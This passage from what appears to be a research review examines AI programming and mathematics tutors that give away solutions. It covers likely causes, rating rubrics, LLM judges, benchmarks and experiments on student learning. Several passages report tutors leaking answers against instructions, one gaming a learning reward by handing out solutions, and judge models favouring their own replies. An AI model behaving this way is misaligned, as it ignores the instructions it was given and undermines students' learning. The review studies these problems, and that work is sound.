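Rewarding a tutor for a student's score on a later test does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) rewarded a mathematics tutor for a simulated student's gain on a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden during the test. Without a separate penalty for giving away the solution, the tutor gave it away in 61% of dialogues. Unlike the invented students above, the simulated student, a frozen language model, gained about as much from copying the answer as from working it out. A reward for learning favours hints only if they teach the student more than being given the answer does.

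### Causes that do not depend on raters

Pretraining is the most serious rival explanation. Macina and colleagues blame it alongside single-turn ratings, citing the observation in Google's *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* that pretraining text leans heavily towards questions followed by their answers. On a programming forum, someone posts broken code, someone else posts a working version, and the thread ends. People rarely publish tutoring sessions in which the tutor says little while a student tries and fails several times. A model that has learned to continue such text may therefore supply the corrected code even before it is trained on raters' comparisons.

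Real teaching also involves a lot of telling. Macina and colleagues cite a set of tutoring transcripts in which human tutors used roughly 29% of their moves to give answers or solve the problem jointly with the student. A model that imitated these tutors perfectly would over-help some of the time.

Models may also exaggerate the habits they imitate. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared model feedback on school essays with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. Requests for mechanical fixes, such as corrected spelling, made up 48% of the teachers' feedback and 73% of the models'. Further training of two small models on human-written examples did not broaden the kinds of work they gave students. Tan and colleagues suggest that the sameness comes from repetitive routines in human examples and a bias towards typical answers in later training,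 but their data do not separate the two.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, offer the broadest evidence for a common origin. They had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had gained over the year. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Their ratings were often higher for teachers whose students gained less, and combining several models made this worse.

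The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in the error. Hardy and Kim infer that much of the error comes from shared pretraining. That is plausible, particularly since classroom transcripts are almost absent from the web, but the study did not vary pretraining. Commercial chat models also go through similar fine-tuning and preference training, which could also make their errors similar. The estimate for prompts is uncertain too, with a median share of 2% of the variation but an interval that runs up to 58%.

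The models in this study judged teaching and did not tutor anyone, so the results provide little direct evidence about over-help. They matter more for developers who replace human raters with a language model, because a model that misjudges good teaching will pass its errors on to any tutor trained on its ratings.

Pretraining does not make over-help inevitable, because recent models over-help much less in some tests. On Macina and colleagues' mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave away the solution in 93% of dialogues, compared with 9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models are also larger, but size is probably not the whole reason, since a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with no tutoring training revealed answers in 96.7% of cases in *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026). That test, though, includes questions such as why the sky is blue, where many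 people would consider a direct answer good teaching.

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which rewards code that passes tests, may also contribute. A hint contains no program to run, so it would earn no reward. Years of such training could easily make working code the default response to broken code. The closest support comes from *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), which reports that rewarding quick solutions increases answer leakage in simulated tutoring. None of the work described here isolates the effect of code rewards on how a model responds to beginners.

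Raters may also prefer long answers. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) cites earlier research in which preference training lengthened replies. A full repair with an explanation of every change is usually longer than a good hint, so raters who like long answers would favour it even if they had no opinion about teaching. But length is a poor guide to over-help, because the entire repair of the array program is one character and a tutor can write a long hint.

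### Missing information and users who want the answer

The model may not know that it is talking to a student, since a pasted program may not show whether it comes from a beginner or an engineer. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models asked for crucial missing information. The 25 models averaged only 24.2%, though the newest at the time scored from 62% to 81%.

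In another test from the same benchmark, simulated users ask for help with a question and request guidance without the answer, usually explaining that they are studying. Missing information therefore cannot explain why a model gives the answer anyway. The average score was 33.5%. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 62.0%, and GPT-5 reached 42.9%. Models typically explained every step and then stated the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that training for question-answering, where the correct answer is the whole objective, may be responsible. These results are for 2025 models, and the automatic judges agreed with one another least on this test.

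Macina and colleagues' newer results suggest that models can avoid over-helping when the prompt clearly describes the desired behaviour, but do not do so reliably by default. In simulated tutoring, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 for avoiding over-help with an ordinary prompt and 0.97 when the prompt also stated the scoring rubric. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.81.

Models may also give complete answers because users want them. Many students, like professional developers, simply want the fix. This fits the account based on ratings, because a company that trains its models on users' approval will train them to satisfy that preference. But users' wishes do not explain why the simulated students in *HumanAgencyBench* received the answer even though they asked for guidance.

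### What a model says about teaching

A model might over-help because it has learned a poor theory of teaching. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 short descriptions of AI behaviour in education, two at a time. The descriptions were based on principles from a panel of experts. The model compared every pair ten times, answering only "A" or "B", giving 102,960 answers.

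GPT-5.1's choices were very consistent. If it chose one description over a second and the second over a third, it almost never chose the third over the first. One of its five favourite descriptions was of an AI that shows several examples, asks "What do you notice?" and lets the learner find the pattern. The experts agreed that an AI should support this kind of active learning. GPT-5.1's stated preferences are therefore roughly those that a critic of over-help would want.

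These answers may not predict how the model tutors. Autenrieth leaves that question to later research, and doesn't settle whether the preferences come from pretraining, human feedback or simply scale. The study tested only one model, in German. A forced choice also removes most of what makes tutoring hard, because the model can endorse guided discovery without having to withhold the fix for a broken program from a frustrated student who asks for it.

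A model's stated preferences may not match how it responds. When Sturgeon and colleagues were designing their benchmark, they tried multiple-choice questions but dropped them because models picked options that did not match their own open-ended replies. GPT-5.1's stated preferences do count against the idea that chat models over-help because they don't know the arguments for guided learning, but a model can give the arguments for hints and still fix the code itself.

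### The same model before and after preference training

A direct test would give the same beginners' programs to one model just before and just after ordinary preference training, and count the complete repairs each version produces. *Grounding Gaps* comes closest, but it tested emotional support conversations and measured how closely a model matched human supporters in choosing when to ask a follow-up question, check what someone meant, or show understanding.

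The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations, and this agreement did not change. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Agreement fell for all three kinds of behaviour as training went on. It fell further in Llama models trained on real human feedback, by about 40% on average.

In the Mistral training data, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred examples and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This difference would be expected if training on ratings favors complete answers, but the preferences were synthetic, so they are not evidence of what human raters like.

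After preference training, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but checked what people meant slightly more often, in 0.9% of messages, up from 0.5%. The main change was that its questions and acknowledgements came at different points than the human supporters' did. In tutoring, bad timing could lead to over-help or under-help.

These experiments show that preference training changes when a model asks questions, and Liang and colleagues show that immediate ratings can reward behaviour that people later regret. It is still an inference that the same process makes chat models write complete repairs for novice programmers, because none of these studies measured how often ordinary raters prefer a full repair to a good hint when a beginner is asking. The 80% in the example was invented. A developer could measure the real figure fairly cheaply with a few hundred beginners' programs and some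 paid raters.

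## Teachers' and automatic ratings of AI answers

Staff at UNSW have twice rated what language models wrote about their students' errors. In 2023 they found too much code in about half of the explanations. In 2025, with a newer model, they found over-help in only 5%. The two figures are hard to compare because the criteria also changed.

### The 2023 ratings

Taylor and colleagues offered `dcc --help` to 2,565 students in UNSW's first two programming courses, and 93% of them used it at least once. The researchers randomly selected 200 of its explanations for compile-time errors and 200 for run-time errors. Four reviewers rated 100 each. Three had co-written the paper, and the fourth was a student who had taught introductory computing for two years. The four first rated 15 other explanations together to agree on what the rating questions meant.

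| Reviewers' judgement | Compile-time errors | Run-time errors | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptually accurate | 90% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Contains no inaccuracy | 78% | 53% | 0.45 |
| Guidance is correct | 93% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Relevant to the error | 92% | 75% | 0.45 |
| Complete | 72% | 39% | 0.43 |
| Gives the solution in code | 48% | 49% | 0.73 |
| As good as a tutor's | 72% | 45% | 0.45 |

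The model did worse on run-time errors in every respect except that it gave away code just as often. Since only 66% of the run-time guidance was correct, some of that code may also have been wrong.

The last column shows how well the reviewers agreed on 40 explanations that all four rated. Kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
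```

Two reviewers who each answer "yes" at random half the time will agree on about half of the explanations. With that level of chance agreement, a κ of 0.73 means that the study's reviewers agreed on about 87%. This was the highest agreement in the study, probably because code is easy to spot. Whether an explanation is complete, or as good as a tutor's, is much more subjective.

Taylor and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the model produced code despite the ban, and suggested that software could strip code blocks from the replies. They added that students could use ChatGPT anyway, whereas their own tool warned heavy users to slow down, which is a reasonable defence of offering it. Three of the people who had marked the code as too much help also co-wrote the paper that called it harmless. Both judgements could be right if students read the explanation and treated the code as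 an illustration.

### Why a check for code is not enough

A yes/no question about code is quick and fairly reliable, but it also flags some good teaching as a fault. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, collected 170 real questions from a first course in Python. One student had written `math.radians(x1)` to convert an angle but never stored the result. The teacher explained this and added the line `x1 = math.radians(x1)`. An expert who was told not to give complete code solutions later wrote a model answer to the same question and included almost the same line.

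A strict check for code would fail both of them. Yet it is hard to show a beginner how to store a value in Python without writing an assignment. Some of the code the UNSW reviewers counted may have been this kind of example. The reviewers also did not rate human tutors' answers for comparison.

The check also misses over-help written in plain English. *Narrowing the Gap* (Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the UNSW group, therefore replaced it with three criteria. A reply passes No Solution if it does not directly give the full solution "either in code or prose". It passes No Overhelp if it avoids over-direction and leaves the student room to solve the problem. It passes Socratic if it guides the student towards a repair and includes at least one relevant guiding question or statement.

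*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a test of tutors in school mathematics and science, has a more detailed rule for answer leakage. The rater first checks whether the student has already stated the content, because repeating it is not a leak. Otherwise, the tutor leaks if it reveals any result, value, concept or reasoning link that the student was expected to reach alone. The tutor may ask a question or hint at the direction of reasoning.

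These rules can give different verdicts on the same reply. Suppose a tutor answers the student whose loop starts at 1 and leaves slot 0 of the array empty:

> Slot 0 never gets a value because your loop starts at 1. Make it start at 0 instead. Why do you think C needs that?

| Criterion | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No solution code (2023) | Pass | The reply contains no code |
| No Solution | Fail | The second sentence is the whole repair |
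| No Overhelp | Probably fail | The student only has to change one character, though a lenient rater might give credit for the final question |
| Socratic | Pass | The reply gives guidance and asks a relevant question |
| Answer leakage | Leak | The tutor found the cause and the repair |

The reply that `dcc --help` actually gave could produce the opposite pattern. It told the student to add `numbers[0] = 0;`, so it fails the check for code. But a rater who thinks the real fix is in the loop could pass it on No Solution, because the suggested line only hides the bug.

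A tutor can also give away too much by asking a question. Zhao and colleagues let the same turn count as both scaffolding and a leak, because asking a student to do a calculation can reveal the key step.

### Untuned models in 2025

Lee Solano and colleagues tested models on errors that UNSW students had encountered between February 2024 and February 2025. Four experienced teachers of the first programming course rated the replies to 100 of these errors, half compile-time and half run-time, without knowing which model had written each reply. The researchers gave every model the same new prompt, with instructions to clarify the error in one sentence, then give possible causes in one or two sentences and hints in one or two more, without any solutions in code.

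The teachers also rated the explanations that students had originally received from the tool, by then called DCC Help. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written these with the tool's prompt. The table gives the share of replies that passed. It omits the models the researchers had trained further for this task.

| Source of the replies | Correct | No Solution | No Overhelp | Socratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
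| Original DCC Help | 86% | 74% | 70% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 81% | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 82% | 95% | 65% |

The teachers rated 95% of GPT-4.1's replies as free of over-help, but they also found the full solution in 18%. At least 13 of the 100 replies therefore gave the solution and still passed No Overhelp, which should hardly be possible under the written definitions. Small bugs are a likely explanation, because naming a missing semicolon already gives the whole solution.

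A reply can pass No Overhelp and still be poor. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, did well on both measures of restraint but was correct only 74% of the time, and a model that misidentifies the bug is unlikely to reveal the fix. Only 34% of GPT-4.1's replies about compile-time errors and 30% of its replies about run-time errors met all eight of the study's criteria, which also included clarity and completeness.

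### Model, prompt or rubric

The old 48% figure counts solutions given in code, so it is closest to GPT-4.1's 18% failure rate on No Solution, not its 5% on No Overhelp. The original DCC Help replies link the two studies because teachers rated the same tool in both. Its failure rate was about 48% in 2023 and 26% in the later study. GPT-4o mini may have behaved better than its predecessor, but the raters and the question were also different. The later question's wording, "the full solution", excludes a partial fix that a reviewer in 2023 might have counted as too much code.

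GPT-4.1's 18% is 8 percentage points lower than the old tool's 26%. With 100 replies from each source, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so GPT-4.1 shows no clear improvement over the old tool on the criterion closest to the original one.

On No Overhelp, GPT-4.1's pass rate was 25 points higher than that of the original replies, a gap too large to put down to luck. However, both the model and the prompt had changed. Llama-3.1-8B also had the new prompt and passed about as often as the original replies, so the prompt does not prevent over-help by itself. GPT-4.1 passed 22 points more often than Llama with the same prompt, which shows that the choice of model matters a lot. How much the prompt contributed is unknown, because the researchers did not test GPT-4.1 with the old prompt or GPT-3.5 with the new one.

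The level of agreement between the teachers adds some doubt. Lee Solano and colleagues measured it with Gwet's AC1, a relative of κ meant for cases where nearly every reply gets the same verdict. AC1 for No Overhelp was 0.72, close to the 0.73 of 2023 but weaker evidence of agreement. About 85% of all the rated replies passed. If the replies that all four teachers rated passed at the same rate, an AC1 of 0.72 means that two teachers agreed on roughly 79% of them. Two people who each passed 85% of replies at random would agree on about 75%. The teachers clearly thought over-help was rare in most of these models, but they often disagreed about which replies over-helped.

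The teachers' agreement was 0.50 for No Solution and −0.12 for Socratic. The Socratic figure is lower than chance would predict, so a score of 65% on that criterion means little.

### Language models as judges

Lee Solano and colleagues used LLM judges, language models that score another model's answers against a rubric, because they had 64,000 replies to rate and four teachers can rate only a few hundred. Each judge received the student's program, the error, the reply and the criteria. It first wrote its own explanation of the error to compare with the reply, then gave a verdict on each criterion. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B each judged every reply, and a reply passed a criterion only if all three models passed it.

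The judges' agreement with the teachers, again measured in AC1, was 0.74 on No Solution and 0.71 on No Overhelp. It was 0.08 on Socratic, but the teachers did not agree among themselves on that label, so no judge could have matched them.

An automatic judge can distort a comparison between models even when overall agreement is decent. On No Solution, the teachers scored GPT-4.1 at 82% and the original DCC Help replies at 74%, a gap of 8 points, while the judges scored them at 97% and 64%, a gap of 33 points. GPT-4.1 was one of the judges, and Lee Solano and colleagues suspect that the panel favoured its own members' replies.

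Small models can be far too generous when they judge tutoring replies. Lane and Kageler (2026) first tried them as judges in *CSTutorBench*, and one of them, Phi-4, gave a model's replies 91% to 96% of the available points, whereas a human rater gave the same replies 61%. They switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and rewrote its instructions until its totals came close to the human ones for most of the models they checked, but still had a person review every judgement.

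A carefully refined rubric helps raters agree. For Zhao and colleagues, three education researchers refined the rubric in four workshops and then rated 180 tutor turns separately. Their agreement on answer leakage was 0.93 on a scale similar to κ, and the LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.87. Agreement on scaffolding was lower, at 0.81 among the researchers and 0.79 with the judge. In one scaffolding example, the judge mistakenly gave a tutor credit for asking a student to recall why a fluid is called supercritical, although the tutor supplied the reason in its next sentence.

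High agreement between human and automatic ratings shows only that both follow the same rule, which may not be a good one. Zhao and colleagues instructed their automatic judge to count naming the key concept as a leak. Under that rule, telling a beginner that array indexes in C start at 0 can count as a leak, though many teachers would call it a good hint.

Some published agreement figures also have a weak basis. Van Mullem and colleagues' judge gives each answer 0 to 5 points for covering what an expert would teach. It matched the expert's score exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in 92%. But they measured this on the same 100 answers they had used to improve the judge's instructions, so the judge would probably do worse on new ones. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal, as the disagreement among Kadir's three judges showed.

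### Benchmarks for teaching

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. For years, the programming and mathematics benchmarks that developers cared about measured whether a model could solve problems. A good tutor needs that ability, but it is not enough.

MathTutorBench, from 2025, tests both solving and teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of tutoring research, reports that models' teaching scores on it do not rise with their solving scores. A developer therefore can't assume that the model best at solving math problems will also be the best math tutor. In the BEA 2025 shared task, a research competition, participants built systems to assess the teaching ability shown in AI tutors' replies. The review concludes from the results that automatic assessment is still imperfect.

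Lane and Kageler's CSTutorBench does something similar for programming, though for younger novices. Its 17 questions concern children aged about 11 to 14 who program a virtual robot by dragging blocks together. Eight of the questions test whether the model can give a hint about a bug without revealing the solution. In July 2026, 11 open models from six families scored between 6% and 81% on these eight questions. The models were prompted to guide students towards discovery instead of stating fixes.

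A model's size was a poor predictor of its restraint. Nemotron, with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tied for the top score on hints with two Gemma models of about 30 billion. The newer Gemma model scored 20 points higher than the older one on the whole benchmark, but the two scored the same on hints.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 6%. It was good at giving students a clear next step, but it kept carrying out the step for them. Lane and Kageler call this a "helpfulness compulsion" and think that training on human feedback probably reinforced it, though their scores can't test that. Training to produce working code may also make models worse at withholding it. Qwen3-Coder, which its developers specialised for writing programs, scored 44%, while two general-purpose Qwen models scored 69%. This is only a hint, because the test had eight questions worth two points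 each, so the gap is four points out of 16.

### Newer measurements on programming help

Rating single replies may understate how often a tutor gives away the answer. In *SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played a Socratic tutor in 159 Python debugging conversations with simulated students. It disclosed the solution too early in 7% of its turns. The conversations averaged five rounds, and 33% of them contained at least one premature disclosure, which is enough to give the student the answer. If each reply independently carried a 5% risk of failure, like GPT-4.1's rate on No Overhelp, the chance of at least one failure in five replies would be about 23%.

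An LLM judge also counted these disclosures. Its agreement with a human rater was high (κ = 0.83), but the rater was one undergraduate who checked 40 turns. At these rates, 40 random turns would include only two or three disclosures.

A tutor can also take over the student's thinking without revealing the solution. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) simulated conversations about 150 programming problems, each with several valid solutions. The simulated student proposed one approach, and they recorded whether the tutor worked with it or steered the student to another. Four open models supported the student's approach, or gave advice that suited any approach, in only 28% to 59% of conversations.

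In one example, a student has a workable plan that moves two markers through a list. The tutor acknowledges the plan and then directs the student to a faster method. It writes no code and gives no final answer, so it could pass a check for leaked solutions, but it has made the main design decision for the student. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, supported the student's approach in 47% to 59% of cases. The same model seldom gave away the solution in Macina and colleagues' mathematics dialogues, which suggests that withholding solutions and respecting a student's own plan are separate skills. However, the programming problems come from a collection that is harder than most first-year exercises, and beginners may have fewer workable plans.

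Van Mullem and colleagues report the most favourable result for a recent commercial model. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the answers the course's teachers had actually given. But the teachers answered under time pressure, and the score depends mainly on covering the right teaching points. A reply could cover them all and still do too much of the student's work.

None of these studies tested the leading closed models of late 2026 on beginners' programs. The nearest evidence is Macina and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics.

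### Good replies and learning

All these ratings cover only what the tutor wrote. A reply that leaves "room for problem solving" helps only if the student then tries to solve the problem, and the student may instead give up, guess, or paste the program into another chatbot.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* shows that many studies of AI tutoring evaluate only the AI's reply. It coded 88 studies published between 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 77 (87.5%) evaluated teaching beyond checking whether the answer was correct, but only 34 (38.6%) reported any later outcome for the learner or the task, such as whether the student finished the exercise. Ten measured how much real people learned, and just one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

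These are not failure rates, as the review stresses, because researchers can build a better judge or a simulated student without running a class. The review also looks separately at the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, where a learning test would be more natural. Only the same ten studies (16%) provide evidence about learning.

*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) analysed real conversations between programming students and an AI. Overall, the style of a reply was only weakly associated with how engaged the student was in the next turn. The differences between styles were larger when students were confused, debugging or asking for code. A rater who sees only a program and one reply usually doesn't know which of these situations the student was in.

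To find out whether ratings predict learning, researchers would have to rate the replies students received and then test the same students without help. Hardy and Kim found that language models often gave higher ratings to school mathematics teachers whose students had gained less, and the programming ratings don't rule out the same problem.

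## Experiments with AI that answers freely

Since 2023, several teams have tested whether students learn from unrestricted chat models. They let a random half of the participants use a model during practice, then tested everyone without it. Participants with AI usually did better during practice. On the unaided tests, some teams found that these participants did worse than the others, some found no clear difference, and one found that they did better.

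### Better marks, weaker memory

The experiment closest to an ordinary first course took place at UNSW. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year computer science students 30 minutes to write three small C functions, which automatic tests marked. They randomly assigned students to use either ChatGPT-4.5 or Google with its AI features switched off, balancing the groups by gender. Afterwards the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and answered them again 48 hours later. The results cover 55 of the 59 students.

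| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code that students called their own | 45% | 81% |

The gaps in recall correspond to effect sizes of −0.71 and −0.77. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the margin of error is a little over half a standard deviation either way, so the true loss could be modest or very large. The ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with, and did not forget noticeably faster over the two days.

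The quiz covered both general programming concepts and details of the student's own solution, such as how it handled unusual inputs. The first question asked students to give a line of the code they had just handed in. In the web search group, 85% could do so accurately, compared with 48% in the ChatGPT group.

Recall of code is a strange measure of learning. If a student pasted in a function from ChatGPT, failing to recall a line of it mostly confirms that the student didn't write it. Teachers also care much less about whether students can recite last week's homework than about whether they can write the next loop. Still, a student who remembers nothing about a function probably didn't figure out how it worked.

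That question was worth only 2 of the quiz's 20 points. Based on the numbers of accurate, partial and failed answers, the groups differed on it by nearly 0.6 points on average, about a quarter of the total gap of 2.4 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the other nine questions. Bergh and Vassar don't report those separately, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap concerned C in general and how much concerned this particular code.

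The experiment gives good evidence that students with ChatGPT knew less about the work they submitted, which should worry anyone who marks such work as proof of knowledge. It gives weaker evidence that they learned less C, because it did not test whether students could write a new function alone.

### Writing new programs alone

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments at a German university. Students spent 45 minutes working through 24 short Python lessons, each with an explanation, an example and one exercise. Nearly four in five had never used Python. Some had a chat window connected to GPT-3.5, which could solve every exercise. Before and after the lessons, everyone took a 20-minute test of 20 programming questions without AI, and each correct answer in the final test earned them a euro.

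In the first experiment, with 107 students, scores rose by 5.4 questions in the AI group and 4.8 in the other group. In the second, with 69 students, they rose by 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the margins of error on the differences are about 1.3 and 1.7 questions. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but a small loss or a useful gain is possible.

An older experiment had a similar outcome. In 2023, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices learning Python access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. According to Bergh and Vassar, Codex significantly improved coding performance but had no significant effect on tests taken immediately afterwards or a week later. Bergh and Vassar also describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Manal Alanazi and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Students with AI finished programming tasks faster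 and scored higher on them, but had no significant advantage in learning success or ease of understanding.

The clearest drop in scores on a test of programming knowledge was among developers who were not beginners. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience. All used Python every week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

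Developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of −0.74. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points. A relative fall of 17% would mean the developers without AI averaged about 90%, and they scored far below that.

The developers with AI were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without it did not. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging. Developers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that resolving those errors taught them how Trio works. This is plausible, since some of the error messages concerned the same concepts as the quiz, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI. If they are right, a chat model that resolves a beginner's errors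 also takes away some of what the beginner would have learned by resolving them.

It is hard to know how far this applies to novices. The developers were new to Trio, but they already knew how to read and debug programs. A first-year student working without AI has fewer of these skills to rely on and might learn less from the same three errors.

### Giving up sooner

Finding a bug takes persistence as well as knowledge, and AI may affect persistence too. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The tasks were fractions and reading comprehension, not programming. The researchers gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answer to each problem, so that typing "answer?" was enough to get it. They then removed the AI without warning and set three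 more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, but that difference was not significant in the second and largest experiment.

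The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check without understanding fractions. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost far more of its weaker members. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and used a pretest taken without AI in the second experiment. The effect size fell from −0.45 to −0.20, and the smaller estimate is more reliable.

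They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the other group had just practised 11 or 12 fraction problems for themselves. People may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant halfway through. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and people took the test immediately, when any annoyance would be strongest. Their pay also didn't depend on correct answers, whereas a student in an exam has a good reason to keep trying.

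### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The others could use only ordinary sources. Supervisors watched both groups.

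On a five-question test without any aids, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3% (an effect size of 0.28). On a surprise ten-question test a week later, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, over an average of 50.0% (0.21 standard deviations). Students also wrote a new essay that day without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. The differences on the surprise test and the essay both fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

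About three quarters of the gain remained when measured in standard deviations, but only a little over half remained in percentage points. The two figures differ because individual scores vary more on a five-question test than on a ten-question one.

Cheating probably explains some of the gain on the first test. Students who had been allowed AI broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the effect. When they excluded students who admitted breaking the rules, the effect fell to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the delayed test a week later, so cheating didn't affect that result, though it is less certain. But only about two thirds of the AI group used the ChatGPT account, so the average gain for those who did was probably larger than for the group as a whole.

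The result may not carry over to programming exercises. The test covered facts and concepts, which a chat model supplies when it explains how gene editing works, but students learn to write loops mostly by writing them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking ChatGPT what "uninitialised" means than for asking it to repair the program.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that gave students AI and later tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments cover subjects from mathematics to medicine and include tutors designed to hold back answers, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when beginners use an ordinary chat model for programming.

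### Different tests and different amounts of time

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In this table, the figures for Lehmann and colleagues are the difference in improvement divided by the spread of improvements. The other figures are the published effect sizes.

| Experiment | Participants | Unaided test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 first-year students | Recall of concepts and their own code | −0.71 at once, −0.77 after 48 hours |
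| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Quiz on the new library | −0.74 at once |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | New fraction problems | −0.20 at once |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 107 and 69 students | New Python problems | About +0.2 at once, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Facts and concepts | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |

The two largest losses come from the two smallest experiments, both of which used quizzes closely tied to the task participants had just done. Such a quiz is difficult for anyone who handed the task to a chat model, regardless of what else they learned. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size. Shen and Tamkin's pilot with 20 people had an effect size of −1.7, more than twice that of their main experiment.

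The delay before testing explains little so far, because nobody in this group of studies tested students after more than a week. Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties suggests that students who struggled without AI should retain more over time. Bergh and Vassar saw no sign of this, but they waited only 48 hours, and the first quiz gave both groups practice for the second. A programming course lasts for months, and a student who never quite learned arrays in week three may not have trouble until week eight.

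Time on task probably matters more. At UNSW, students could stop when they finished, and those with ChatGPT spent about a third less time. On the hardest task they spent 5.9 minutes, while the others spent 11.4. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less because they thought less, or just because they looked at the code for less time. Bergh and Vassar say their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

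Contractor and Reyes largely removed this difference. Students had little else to do in the laboratory, and both groups spent about 33 minutes learning. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, students had to stay for the full 45 minutes. In the second experiment, the AI group used its spare time to get through more exercises, 18.0 compared with 14.3 for the others. AI did no clear harm in either setting, where saving time didn't mean studying less.

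Shorter study time can't be the whole explanation, though. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study spent about as long on their tasks with AI as without it, and they still learned less. Whether AI shortens study time at home depends on how students use the time it saves, since they may go on to the next exercise or stop studying.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

Participants given the same chat model used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted most of them into six groups.

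| What the developers did | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed the coding over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
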